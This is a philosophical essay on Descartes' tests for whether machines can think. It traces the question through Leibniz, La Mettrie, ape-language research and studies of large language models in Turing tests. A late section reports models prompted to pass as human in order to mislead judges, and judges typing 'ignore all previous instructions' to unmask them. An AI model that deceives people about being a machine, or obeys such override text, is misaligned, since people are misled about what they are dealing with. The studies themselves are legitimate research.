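Leibniz sees that this undermines Descartes' argument. He writes that "nothing that happens on the outside of a man" can refute the materialists, because the body does everything it would do if they were right and there were no immaterial soul. The objection that, by Cartesian reasoning, other people might be automata too had troubled Bayle, but Leibniz welcomes it and says it is exactly what he needs for the half of his theory about the body.

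Leibniz did not doubt that other people have souls. Each of us is aware of an "I" that perceives what happens in the body, and he thought it reasonable to suppose that the same is true of others. Unlike Cordemoy, he did not require a conversation with them first. He also believed that animals have souls, which perceive and remember, but he thought they draw conclusions differently from people. An animal expects events to follow one another as they did before, whereas a person can also prove necessary truths, such as those of geometry.

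Speech can still be a reliable sign of thought on this theory. If two clocks always agree, you can tell what time one shows by looking at the other, even though neither moves the other's hands. In the same way, we can infer what Caesar is thinking from his words. But we must already know that the clocks agree, and we cannot learn this by looking at only one. Listening to Caesar would not show us that he had a soul, because his body would have made the same sounds without one.

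### Why a talking machine would not perceive

Leibniz grants that a body could do all this mechanically, but he firmly denies that it could think mechanically. In the preface to the *New Essays*, he argues that a thing's natural qualities must arise from its nature, so that anyone who fully understood the thing could see how it came to have them. Someone who studies the wheels of a watch can see how it tells the time, but we cannot conceive how sizes, shapes and motions could combine to produce something that senses or thinks. Leibniz concludes that thought is not natural to matter. God must either join matter to a substance that thinks by its own nature or make matter think by a miracle, and Leibniz does not believe that God performs miracles in the ordinary course of events. To him, Locke's suggestion that God might give matter the power to think is like saying that a watch tells the time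 by a "horological faculty" and doesn't need wheels.

In the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz asks us to imagine a machine that thinks and perceives, enlarged until we could walk into it as we walk into a mill. We would find parts pushing one another, but nothing to explain a perception. *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* interprets the passage as meant to show only that we should not look for perception in a machine. On this reading, the passage is not meant to establish the further claim that we should look for it in a simple substance, Leibniz's term for a thing without parts, such as a soul.

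The mill helps explain why Leibniz treats speech and perception so differently. A visitor inside a talking machine could in principle follow the whole process, from the air striking its ear to the sound leaving its mouth, and every stage would be a motion. But if the machine were also aware of the question, the visitor would have to explain something that does not seem to be a motion.

The visitor to Leibniz's mill may miss perception because he is looking at the parts too closely. Leibniz had designed a calculating machine, and a person small enough to stand inside it would see wheels turning but no addition. Leibniz could reply that the wheels add only for somebody who reads the result, whereas a person feels pain whether or not anyone else observes it.

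Locke based a different objection on gravity. Isaac Newton's work had persuaded him that pieces of matter attract one another in a way he could not conceive, and he concluded that God can give bodies powers that we cannot derive from our idea of a body. Leibniz refused to accept gravity on these terms either. He granted that nature contains things we don't understand, but not that it contains anything no creature could ever understand. Even if Leibniz is right, a better mind than ours might see how matter could think. Leibniz himself had appealed to better minds when Bayle could not believe that a ship could reach port with nobody steering. But he could say roughly how such a mind would build the ship, while Locke had no comparable account of how matter would think.

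## La Mettrie's talking ape and talking machine

Leibniz had compared Locke's thinking matter to a watch that tells the time by a "horological faculty". The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie, in *Man a Machine* (*L'Homme machine*), also used a timepiece to criticise Locke, but as a materialist. He says that asking whether matter in itself can think is like asking whether matter in itself can tell the time. A watch can tell the time, although a lump of brass cannot, because of the way its parts fit together. In his view the brain thinks for the same reason and needs no immaterial soul.

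*Man a Machine* came out in Leiden at the end of 1747. La Mettrie (1709–1751) had spent two years dissecting bodies and had served as a doctor to the French guards. Frederick the Great of Prussia later gave him refuge and a pension, and wrote a eulogy of him that appears in the 1912 edition of the book. According to Frederick, La Mettrie caught a violent fever on campaign and concluded from it that thought depends on the working of the bodily machine. His first book on the subject helped to drive him out of France, and the Calvinists, Catholics and Lutherans of Leiden then united against him over *Man a Machine*.

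If La Mettrie was right, animals and machines fail Descartes' language test only because of how they happen to be built, and a good teacher or engineer might enable them to pass. He proposed starting with an ape.

### The ape at school

La Mettrie had noticed that some animals learn to speak and sing, and can hit a note as exactly as a musician, while the ape, which shows more intelligence, cannot. He could think of no reason except "some defect in the organs of speech", and he doubted that it was beyond remedy.

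La Mettrie would choose a large ape, neither too young nor too old, with an intelligent face and behaviour to match. Most of the apes that reached Europe were too old, he wrote. He did not consider himself worthy to teach it, so he would send it to Johann Conrad Amman, a Swiss physician who had taught deaf people to speak but had been dead for more than twenty years, or to an equally skilled teacher. Apes can see and hear, and La Mettrie thought they understood signs so well that they would beat Amman's pupils at any other game or exercise. With great effort, an ape might also learn to copy the movements of pronunciation. It would then be "a little gentleman", with as much matter or muscle for thinking as we have.

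La Mettrie admits that he doesn't dare decide whether an ape's organs could ever articulate words, and says only that it would surprise him if speech were absolutely impossible for an animal so like us. He mentions Locke's parrot in support, along with the naturalist Abraham Trembley's recent discovery that freshwater polyps could multiply by dividing, which nobody would have believed until Trembley saw it. This is a fair warning against calling things impossible, but it applies as much to polyps as to apes, so it gives no reason to expect speech from apes in particular.

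### How Amman taught deaf people to speak

Amman was born at Schaffhausen in 1669, according to the biographical entry *Amman, John Conrad*, and was about twenty-three when he published his method in *The Talking Deaf Man* (1692). He promises there that a deaf person of sound mind, old enough to learn and not tongue-tied, will speak "readily enough" within two months. His star pupil was Esther Kolard, the daughter of a Haarlem merchant.

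Amman begins with the voice. A deaf pupil who sees the teacher's mouth open cannot tell whether he is speaking or yawning. Amman therefore puts the pupil's hand on Amman's throat, which trembles when he makes a sound, then moves the hand to the pupil's own throat and tells him to do the same. He calls this trembling the hearing of deaf people. Next, the pupil practises the vowels at a mirror to see whether his jaw, tongue and lips are moving as the teacher's do. Amman teaches only two or three letters a day. When a pupil tries for one letter and produces another, Amman nods as though he had wanted that one, and writes it down so that the pupil will connect the sound with its written shape.

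For *m*, the pupil shuts his lips and uses his voice, so the sound has to come out through the nose. Esther Kolard could already say "Pappa", but her father had tried more than a thousand times to teach her "Mamma" before Amman succeeded. For *l*, Amman gently pinches the pupil's nostrils so that the sound does not turn into *n*. The hardest letter is *r*, which two of his six pupils never got quite right. Most other consonants are only breath, and the pupil can feel them on his hand. Amman recommends winter for these lessons because the breath is visible then.

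The pupil then joins letters into syllables, reads aloud, and repeats what he sees on Amman's lips. Only after this does Amman teach him what the words mean, treating him "like new-born Babes" and beginning with the names of familiar things. To help him learn the forms of words, Amman uses a device with five turning rings, which carry prefixes, initial letters, vowels, final letters and endings. By turning the rings, the pupil can spell an enormous number of German words, and presumably many combinations that are not German words.

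This understandably impressed La Mettrie. Amman's pupils had been silent for a reason unrelated to their intelligence, and he had taught them to speak by using sight and touch in place of hearing. La Mettrie hoped that a teacher could do the same for the ape. But Amman insisted on pupils with sound speech organs, so he would have turned away an ape whose organs were defective. He warned that people whose organs are "altogether unfit" may learn to write and to understand others, but will never speak.

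### Words first, then thoughts

Amman's pupils pronounced words before they understood them, which suited La Mettrie's theory of the mind. He predicts that the ape will learn "to pronounce, and consequently to know, a language". Arnaud (2022), in *Speaking Machines, the Trial of Articulation, and Deaf Education in Modern France*, explains that for La Mettrie, learning to utter words and learning what they mean were closely connected. In La Mettrie's theory, a word leaves a trace in the brain through the ear or, for a deaf pupil, through the trembling of the throat. Repetition then links the trace to an idea.

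La Mettrie illustrates the power of signs with a small child holding some bits of straw. The child sees them only vaguely and cannot count them. If somebody attaches a little flag to one piece and another flag to a second, and calls them 1 and 2, the child can tell the two apart, see that one and one make two, and go on to learn all of arithmetic. La Mettrie thinks that all our knowledge grew in this way. Signs enabled the brain to distinguish things and compare them, and thinking consists of such comparisons. Before people had words, he says, they were one more species of animal, with less instinct than the others. He thinks a geometrician learns difficult proofs in much the same way as a monkey learns to take off its little hat and put it on again.

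Descartes, by contrast, believed that we first have thoughts and then use words to declare them, so we may suspect that a creature that never speaks has nothing to say. If La Mettrie is right, an ape's silence shows only that nobody has taught it to speak, and the very dull people whom Descartes compared with his machine could converse because everyone around them had spent years teaching them.

Modern research gives some support to the example of the straws. In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Michael Frank and colleagues tested speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language that has no words for exact numbers. The speakers could match a row of objects with another of the same size while they could see both, but they made mistakes when they had to remember the quantity. Number words seem to help people keep track of quantities. But La Mettrie thought comparison itself depended on signs,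 and the Pirahã speakers could compare the rows without number words.

His theory also has trouble explaining how anyone could have invented signs if people need signs in order to think. La Mettrie raises this problem himself and replies that the names of the "first splendid geniuses" who invented them are lost. He supposes that the people with the finest feelings expressed their surprise, joy and needs by gestures and then by sounds. Descartes would have granted that a dog could express these too, since they are all passions. La Mettrie needed to explain how people went from expressing passions to making statements that express none.

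Amman's pupils also had thoughts before he taught them. La Mettrie claims that Amman gave them ideas and intelligence, "in a word, a soul", but Amman would only take pupils who were quick to learn. According to Arnaud, the bookbinder Pierre Desloges, who had lost his hearing at seven, was probably the first deaf writer to attack the teaching of speech in print. In 1779 he wrote that if teachers suppressed signs, they could only turn deaf people into "speaking machines". He thought that drilling pupils in sounds kept them from the meaning, whereas the signs that deaf people used among themselves trained them to observe and analyse. A pupil who can pronounce a sentence without understanding it is not much better off than the magpie, and Descartes, who counted deaf people's signs as fully equal to words, could have agreed with Desloges.

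### Is it only the organs?

La Mettrie attributes the ape's silence to its organs, but Descartes had already used magpies and parrots to rule out that explanation. Gunderson, in *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, and Machines*, thinks La Mettrie never properly understood this part of the argument. Descartes had to assume that animals' vocal faculties are comparable to ours to show that human speech requires more than a mechanism. La Mettrie challenged that assumption when he blamed the ape's silence on a slight physical difference, but Gunderson thinks he did not realise it.

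La Mettrie never says so, as Gunderson rightly notes, but his remark about singing animals contains the beginnings of a reply. Descartes' magpies prove that some animals can make the sounds of speech, but not that the intelligent ones can. Perhaps no animal has both the parrot's voice and the ape's intelligence.

The reply works only for speech, however. Descartes had also pointed out that people born deaf invent signs, and apes have hands they could sign with. La Mettrie himself says that apes understand our signs extremely well. A lack of teaching wouldn't explain why they don't invent their own, because the deaf people in Descartes' example weren't taught either. La Mettrie doesn't address this objection, which is the strongest one to his argument about the ape.

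Anatomists could at least check whether apes had the organs for speech. The English physician Edward Tyson dissected a young chimpanzee and reported in 1699 that its larynx and brain were remarkably like ours. Since it had these organs and did not talk, he concluded, much as Descartes had, that speech must come from some higher principle. The Dutch anatomist Petrus Camper later dissected orangutans and concluded in 1779 that their anatomy did prevent speech, because of the large air sacs connected to their larynx.

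More recent work supports Tyson's anatomy, though not his explanation. For *Monkey vocal tracts are speech-ready* (2016), Tecumseh Fitch and colleagues took X-ray films of a macaque while it ate, yawned and called. They used the shapes of its throat and mouth to calculate what sounds it could produce, and found that these would be enough for intelligible speech. They also synthesised a macaque's version of "Will you marry me?" They concluded that monkeys have a suitable vocal tract but lack the brain control needed for speech.

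La Mettrie could readily accept this, because the brain is an organ too. He says that a tiny fibre in the wrong place would have made idiots of Erasmus and Fontenelle, two men he considered among the cleverest. But it would mean the school was unlikely to work, because a teacher can pinch a pupil's nostrils but can't rewire its brain.

### Another Prometheus

La Mettrie's other proposal, a talking machine, takes up only part of a sentence. He compares a human being to the planetary clock of the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens, and an ape to an ordinary watch by the Paris watchmaker Julien Le Roy. Showing the movements of the planets takes more wheels and springs than showing the hours. In the same way, he says, the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson needed more skill to make his flute player than his duck, and would have needed still more to make a talking man. La Mettrie thinks we can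 no longer call such a machine impossible, "especially in the hands of another Prometheus". In Greek myth, Prometheus made the first people out of clay.

Vaucanson had shown both machines in Paris in the late 1730s. The duck flapped its wings, swallowed grain and appeared to digest it, although the droppings had been loaded beforehand. The flute player, a life-sized figure, actually played its twelve tunes on a real flute. It had bellows to supply the air, lips that could open, close and move back and forth, a metal tongue, and fingers that covered the holes, all controlled by a pinned barrel. Since the figure already had something like lungs, lips and a tongue, speech seemed a natural next step.

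According to Arnaud, La Mettrie thought Vaucanson's flute player proved that a machine would need only a few more parts to speak. La Mettrie himself was a little more careful, saying that a talking machine would take more skill than anything Vaucanson had yet done. But such a machine would not have troubled Descartes, who had already granted that a machine could utter words. The flute player played the same twelve tunes whoever was listening, and a talking machine built on the same plan would have recited a fixed set of speeches in the same way.

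### What more wheels would have to do

La Mettrie thought he was finishing what Descartes had begun. He praises Descartes as the first to prove completely that animals are pure machines, and dismisses the separate human soul as a "ruse of style" meant to get the doctrine past the theologians. Descartes also defended the soul at length in private letters, which casts doubt on this reading. *La Mettrie and the Cartesianism* argues that materialism could grow only by breaking completely with Descartes, and this seems right about speech. Descartes' main reason for calling animals machines was that they never really speak. People do, so the same reasoning implies that people are not machines. La Mettrie wanted to keep the conclusion about animals but reject the one about people, so he needed a new account of speech.

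La Mettrie also uses the word "machine" differently from Descartes. Descartes denied that animals have minds when he called them machines, but La Mettrie does not. He sees no contradiction in being a machine that feels, thinks and knows right from wrong, and he tells his opponents that the ape, the beaver and the elephant obviously act with intelligence.

In *Creative aspect of language use*, a reissued chapter of *Cartesian Linguistics*, Chomsky (2011) complains that La Mettrie never provides the new account of speech. He credits Descartes with a careful and intensive study of the limits of mechanical explanation and says La Mettrie made no comparable effort. In Superphysics's rewording of the argument, La Mettrie and others replied to Descartes that a more complex organisation of the body could account for human abilities, but they made no serious attempt to show how.

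La Mettrie had to explain what Chomsky calls the creative aspect of language use. Carchidi stresses that speech must be unbounded, free from control by stimuli and appropriate, all at the same time. Someone in front of a red chair may say "red", or "chair", or that his aunt had one like it, and we usually can't tell which feature of the scene he is responding to until he has spoken. Amman's five rings come close to being unbounded, because they produce far more words than anyone would list, but they cannot select a word appropriate to the occasion.

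La Mettrie sketches a mechanism for speech. He compares the fibres of the brain to violin strings, which the sound of a word sets vibrating, so that they repeat it. He also says the brain connects words with the images of things. This would explain how a parrot repeats a word and how a child says "dog" at the sight of a dog, but not how the stranger could tell Cordemoy why the bookshop was closed.

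So Chomsky's complaint is justified, but Descartes is open to a similar one. He thought that no arrangement of organs could choose the right words, and he attributed the choice to a soul without explaining how a soul makes it. Carchidi reports that Chomsky thinks half of the problem has since been solved, because Alan Turing and other twentieth-century mathematicians showed how a finite system can generate an unlimited number of expressions. But why a speaker picks one of them on a given occasion "remains a mystery". La Mettrie could not have known the solution to even the first half. He says he is as content not to understand how matter comes to feel and think as he is not to be able to look at the sun without red glasses.

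### Heads that spoke

Several people did try to build a talking machine. A French priest, Canon Mical, is said to have started on a talking head in the early 1750s, a few years after La Mettrie's book. In 1778 he had one that could say a few phrases, but he destroyed it because he thought it didn't deserve the newspapers' praise. By 1783 he had built two large bronze heads, which he showed to the Academy of Sciences and then to the public. They took turns speaking four sentences in praise of the king, so that they seemed to be having a conversation. Arnaud recounts that Mical presented them at court on the same day as some hot-air balloons, and that the king preferred the balloons. Mical got no money and probably destroyed these heads as well.

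The critics disagreed about the pronunciation. The anatomist Félix Vicq d'Azyr called it a very imperfect imitation of the human voice, while another writer felt that the heads said enough that nobody could deny them "the gift of speech". Visitors who had heard the four sentences soon wanted the heads to say any word in the dictionary. An anonymous count wrote in the *Journal de Paris* that this would not be enough. He thought we understand people so well because they put an intention into what they say, and that we struggle to follow a parrot because it has none.

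Most admirers had more modest hopes for the machine. The journalist Antoine de Rivarol wanted it to preserve the correct pronunciation of French for later centuries. A writer named Montmignon imagined a kind of harpsichord with keys for fourteen "voices" and twenty-two articulations. Deaf people could use it to play their side of a conversation, deciding what to say while the machine produced the sounds.

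The Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen built his machine on the same principle and described it in a book of 1791. A bellows served as the lungs and a reed as the vocal cords. The operator, who sat beside the machine in full view, shaped the sound with one hand over a soft funnel that acted as the mouth, and used small levers to make sounds such as *s*. The machine could say "mama", "papa" and short sentences in French or Latin, in a voice like a child's. Kempelen was already famous for a supposedly mechanical chess player that beat many of its opponents, but a man hidden inside the cabinet controlled it.

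These devices showed that a machine could articulate speech, as La Mettrie had claimed, but Descartes had never denied this. Kempelen's machine could produce many different sentences, but they suited the occasion only because Kempelen chose them. Large language models, which need no mechanical speech organs, may be the first talkers of the kind La Mettrie foresaw.

### Viki, Washoe and Nim

Two hundred years passed before anyone thoroughly tried La Mettrie's idea of teaching an ape to speak. In 1947 the American psychologist Keith Hayes and his wife Catherine took a newborn chimpanzee called Viki into their home in Florida and raised her much like a child. They taught her to speak by a method similar to Amman's. First they withheld food until she made a sound, and then they moved her lips with their fingers to shape it into "mama". Eventually she did this herself, with her own finger. In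 *The intellectual development of a home-raised chimpanzee* (1951), they report that she kept up well with children of her age in tasks that did not require language. But after about three years she could say only "mama", "papa" and "cup", in a hoarse whisper, and perhaps "up".

Viki's results supported what La Mettrie had said about games and exercises, but not his hopes for pronunciation. Allen and Beatrix Gardner, two psychologists in Nevada, thought the problem was using the voice. In 1966 they began teaching American Sign Language to Washoe, a chimpanzee about a year old. Her caretakers communicated only in signs around her. The Gardners counted a sign as learned once three observers had seen her use it spontaneously and appropriately, and she had then done so at least once a day for fifteen days in a row.

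*Teaching sign language to a chimpanzee* (1969) reports that 30 signs had met this standard after 22 months. By the end of the project, after 51 months, 132 signs had met it. Washoe also combined signs. She asked for the refrigerator with the signs for "open", "food" and "drink", although her teachers called it the "cold box". When she saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird".

Washoe's signing was by far the best answer anyone had given to Descartes' point about deaf people. She had not invented her signs, but she used them in situations where nobody had drilled her, and at least once she seemed to have made up a name, signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. That example is doubtful because there was water in front of her as well as a bird, and she may have named one and then the other.

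Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, set out to collect enough evidence to settle such doubts. His chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, whose name was a joke at Chomsky's expense, was born in 1973. Some sixty people taught him over nearly four years, and he learned about 125 signs. His teachers recorded more than 19,000 instances of him combining signs. At first Terrace thought Nim had some grasp of grammar, because he tended to put certain signs in a regular order. "More", for instance, usually came first.

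Terrace changed his mind when he looked closely at the videotapes. In *Can an ape create a sentence?* (1979), he and his colleagues give several reasons:

- Nim's combinations did not grow. Children's sentences get steadily longer, but his average stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs.
- When he did produce a long string, he mostly repeated himself. The longest had sixteen signs, but only five different ones: "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you".
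- Nearly 40 percent of what he signed on the tapes copied all or part of what his teacher had just signed. The figure for young children at a comparable stage is under 20 percent.
- Only about a tenth of his signing began without some prompting from the teacher, and he often interrupted.

Terrace and his colleagues found similar prompting in films of Washoe. By Cordemoy's standard, which excludes echoes and parrots, Nim was at best an occasional speaker. He had learned that moving his hands would get him an orange when he wanted one. Descartes had likewise explained a magpie's "good-day" as a learned way of getting food.

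The Gardners objected that Nim had been poorly taught. His lessons took place in a small bare room, and his teachers kept changing. They had a point, because later observers found that he signed spontaneously much more often when people chatted with him than when they drilled him. La Mettrie, who wanted the most skilful teacher in Europe, would surely have agreed. But even in friendlier surroundings, nobody has reported an ape whose sentences kept getting longer and more varied, as almost any child's do.

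Apes have done better at understanding speech than at producing it. In *Language comprehension in ape and child* (1993), Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues report giving 660 spoken requests to Kanzi, a bonobo who had picked up some English by hearing it around him. Many of the requests were too unusual for him to guess from habit. He carried out about 72 percent correctly, compared with 66 percent for a two-year-old girl. This counts against La Mettrie's claim that the ape would know a language as a consequence of pronouncing it, because Kanzi had come to understand a fair amount of English without being able to pronounce any. Kanzi still does not pass the language test, because Descartes required an answer, and fetching the right object shows only that Kanzi understood the request.

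### Wild bonobos

Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend (2025) studied how wild bonobos communicate without human teaching, whereas the school for apes rests on the assumption that any language apes have must come from us. For *Extensive compositionality in wild bonobos*, they recorded 700 calls and combinations of calls from thirty adults in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They noted about 300 details of the situation for each one, such as what the caller was doing, who was nearby and what happened next. They then estimated the meanings of the calls from these situations, adapting a method from linguistics that estimates a word's meaning from the words around it.

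They found four combinations whose meaning depended on the meanings of the parts. In one, the two meanings were added together, as a rich thief is both rich and a thief. In the other three, one call seemed to modify the other, as "good" in "a good thief" describes his skill at stealing and not his character. Many linguists had thought that only humans did this. The bonobos used one such pair, a peep followed by a whistle, in tense social situations, although the peep alone seems to express a wish and the whistle seems to keep the group together.

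La Mettrie said that the transition from animals to human beings "is not violent", and these bonobo calls are good evidence for this. They also count against Bougeant's view that animals cannot build phrases. Descartes could still say that wanting company and calming a quarrel are matters of passion, and that bonobos have very few calls to combine. The researchers distinguished seven types, which allow only forty-nine possible pairs.

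## Do large language models pass Descartes' test?

Large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, can combine almost any words in any order, whereas bonobos have only a handful of calls to combine. If you ask a model about bonobos, then switch to a blocked drain and joke about both, its replies will nearly always suit what you meant. Descartes said he could not conceive of a machine that did this.

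When researchers announce that a model has passed a test for thinking, they usually mean the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. People easily confuse it with Descartes' language test because the two look so similar, but a machine could pass either one and fail the other.

### The passage Turing marked

Turing began with a party game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and exchange typed messages with a judge, who tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the judge would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version that most people now call the Turing test, the judge has to tell a machine from a person.

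Turing very probably knew Descartes' argument when he wrote this. In June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man", which Turing quoted in his paper the next year. *Descartes' influence on Turing* (Abramson, 2011) describes Turing's copy of the lecture, now at King's College, Cambridge. Two passages have a heavy pencil line beside them. One is the passage Turing quoted, about machines having no feelings. The other, marked hard enough to dent five pages, paraphrases both tests from the *Discourse*, including the machine that cries out when someone touches it.

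Jefferson paraphrased Descartes as saying that no automaton could respond to the sense "of all that could be said in its presence". This is the stronger reading of Descartes' *tout ce qui se dira* ("all that will be said"), because it also covers questions that nobody asks. Jefferson agreed with Descartes that machines would fail, although he thought minds were physical.

Abramson concludes that the passage at least helped Turing form his idea and may have given him all of it. The second possibility is doubtful because, as Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Turing had already described a chess-based form of the game in 1948, the year before Jefferson's lecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also notes that the philosopher Jack Copeland finds the test anticipated in Cordemoy.

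### Two ways to fail

Turing's test requires a machine to pass for a person, while Descartes, in *Discourse on the method*, asks only that it reply fittingly to whatever people say, as even the dullest of them can. The two tests have related purposes, since Descartes introduces his as a way to recognise that a machine is not a real human being. But a machine fails his test by failing to reply fittingly, so it could answer in a very unusual style and still pass.

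A machine that says yes when a judge asks "Are you a machine?" loses Turing's game, but for Descartes it has given a good answer. A machine that multiplies two ten-digit numbers in an instant also loses, though Descartes allowed that machines might do some things better than we do. Turing knew his test was unfair in this way. He granted that a machine might think very differently from a man and so play badly, and he claimed only that we need not worry about this if a machine plays well.

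A machine can also do well in the game without answering well. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Its makers had presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Temtsin and colleagues suspect that this made the judges more patient with its English. The persona would have given Descartes no reason to excuse poor answers, since a thirteen-year-old can answer questions.

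### Five minutes, then fifteen

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first reported the best-known experiment with current models in 2025. In it, 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers took turns as judge and as human witness (Jones and Bergen 2026, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*). The judge exchanged messages with a person on one side of a split screen and a machine on the other, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 of these games.

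In a short prompt, Jones and Bergen told some of the models that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. They gave others a "persona" as well, telling them to behave like a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows written rules. If judges had been guessing at random, they would have chosen ELIZA as the human half the time.

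The table shows how often judges took the machine for the person. The last column comes from a later replication, in which 205 online workers played 396 games of fifteen minutes each. GPT-4.5 was no longer available by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
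| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the people it was up against. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and a machine, and real people do not always match the judges' idea of a person. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it was unhelpful, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

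The scores without the persona are more useful for understanding Descartes. Judges took GPT-4o for a person no more often than they did ELIZA, even though GPT-4o can discuss drains, bonobos and the *Aeneid*, while ELIZA mostly turns the user's own words back into questions. So the game probably doesn't measure how well a machine's answers fit the questions.

### A longer game in New Zealand

Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result. They tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as they could, with judges and witnesses in separate rooms at the University of Canterbury and no time limit. Judges correctly identified the machine in 36 of 37 games, taking about fourteen minutes on average. The researchers also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman, which took about twenty-four minutes. Judges were right in only 16 of those 37 games.

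They conclude that it is premature to claim a model has passed, and suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier successes. Their own results give this explanation little support, because game length did not significantly affect whether the judge was right. A more likely explanation is the model they used, GPT-4-Turbo from 2023, which they told to write in formal language while making frequent grammatical mistakes. Jones and Bergen's judges also spotted GPT-4o easily when it had no persona to play, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions.

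Descartes set no time limit for his test. Temtsin and colleagues are right that Turing's game should run longer, and they recommend about forty-four minutes. Jones and Bergen themselves think a test lasting hours might be more demanding.

### Anything anyone says

To apply the language test to a model, someone talks to it about any subject and checks whether its replies make sense. The test doesn't require a hidden person for comparison or a judge who has to guess which one is the model.

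Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested the witness's knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They were most often right when they did something odd, such as typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though Jones and Bergen can't say whether this tactic helped or whether better judges were just more likely to use it. Descartes would have allowed such messages, since his test covers "everything" said to the witness, including nonsense. Even a very dull person can ask what a row of random letters means, and so can a model. A model that responds to "ignore all previous instructions" by no longer pretending to be human loses Turing's game, but it has still responded to the sense of the words.

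Models also state falsehoods confidently. Carchidi counts these "hallucinations" as a sign that models are poor at pairing words with meanings. They are a serious fault in a source of information, but Descartes did not require answers to be true. He accepted the speech of madmen, and a man who refuses a chair because he thinks he is made of glass has still understood the offer. Similarly, when someone asks for a book and a model invents a title, the answer is false but it fits the request, which is partly why people believe it.

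Judged by its replies alone, a good current model passes the language test as Descartes worded it. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, observes that ordinary users tend to treat models as intelligent, while some experts deny that models have passed even Turing's test, because the models lack important features of human cognition. Those experts require more than Descartes did. He asked only that a machine match the dullest speaker, and it would be hard to name a subject on which a very dull person can respond to a remark and a current model can't. Rapaport also says that a time traveller from the distant past would almost certainly take a language model to be intelligent, though Descartes might first have suspected that a person was hidden inside the machine.

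### A shop in the office

The action test requires a machine to cope with all the situations of life. A model that only exchanges text cannot take most of it, because it cannot do physical tasks such as mopping a wet floor. A paralysed man cannot mop a floor either. The Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that ran from 1991 to 2019, reserved its gold medal for a version of Turing's test that required a robot body. Nobody won the medal, and Temtsin and colleagues know of no current technology that could.

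Companies also use models as agents that operate other software and carry out tasks over many steps, which gives us more to judge. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic described how its model Claude had run a small shop in the company's office. Claude was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and offered a staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff. One morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, although it had no body.

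Very few people could win a medal at the Olympiad, but almost anyone knows that a shop should not sell at a loss. Descartes thought that the same pattern of skill at some tasks and failure at others showed that animals lack reason. If Erion is right that the action test is about common sense, the blazer episode is a clear failure.

Descartes explained such failures by a shortage of organs, each of which does one kind of job. This explanation fits a clock much better than it fits Claude, because no improvement to a clock would enable it to run a shop. When Anthropic repeated the shop experiment later in 2025, with newer models and better software, the shop mostly stopped losing money. The agent still favored fixing the price of onions months in advance, until someone mentioned that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures, which many human shopkeepers would not have known either.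 Agents have improved a good deal since, and a list of their failures goes out of date quickly.

The models' performance in the Turing experiments was uneven in a different way. GPT-4.5 could play a shy young person very well once somebody had written the part, but it did not work out for itself that this would convince a judge. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models are better at seeming human than at discovering how to do so. Descartes might have said that they lacked *connaissance*, the understanding of when to use a skill, though people also often need to be told how to behave at an interview.

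So no model has shown that it can pass the action test, even when physical tasks are excluded. Descartes predicted that machines would fail *infailliblement* (inevitably), but the failures in the shop look like ones a later model can avoid.

### Chomsky's higher standard

Many followers of Chomsky would say that the language test, properly understood, is much harder than this. They would point to the creative aspect of language use, meaning that speech is at once unbounded, free from control by stimuli, and appropriate. A fire alarm is appropriate but always gives the same signal, while words drawn from a hat are free but make no sense. Ordinary speech avoids both problems, and Carchidi describes it as neither determined nor random.

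Carchidi argued in 2024 that language models do not have this ability, and that passing Turing's test would not show that they did. He makes three charges:

- Stimuli control what a model does. It receives text and must produce a likely continuation.
- Models are unbounded only in a weak sense. They can combine words without limit, but this doesn't make their language an instrument of thought.
- Their answers are appropriate only because they serve a goal that people have set, which is to satisfy users.

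He takes all three conditions from Chomsky's reading of Descartes but notes that Chomsky uses them for a different purpose. The Cartesians wanted a test for other minds, while Chomsky wants to describe a kind of freedom that human beings have. A good description of human speech may include things that no judge could check.

### Is freedom from stimuli in Descartes?

The first charge is the most important, but the wording of the test gives it little support. Descartes asks whether a machine can *reply*, so someone has to speak first, and the machine is responding to a stimulus however well it does. Descartes denied that a machine could arrange its words in varied ways to suit the remark.

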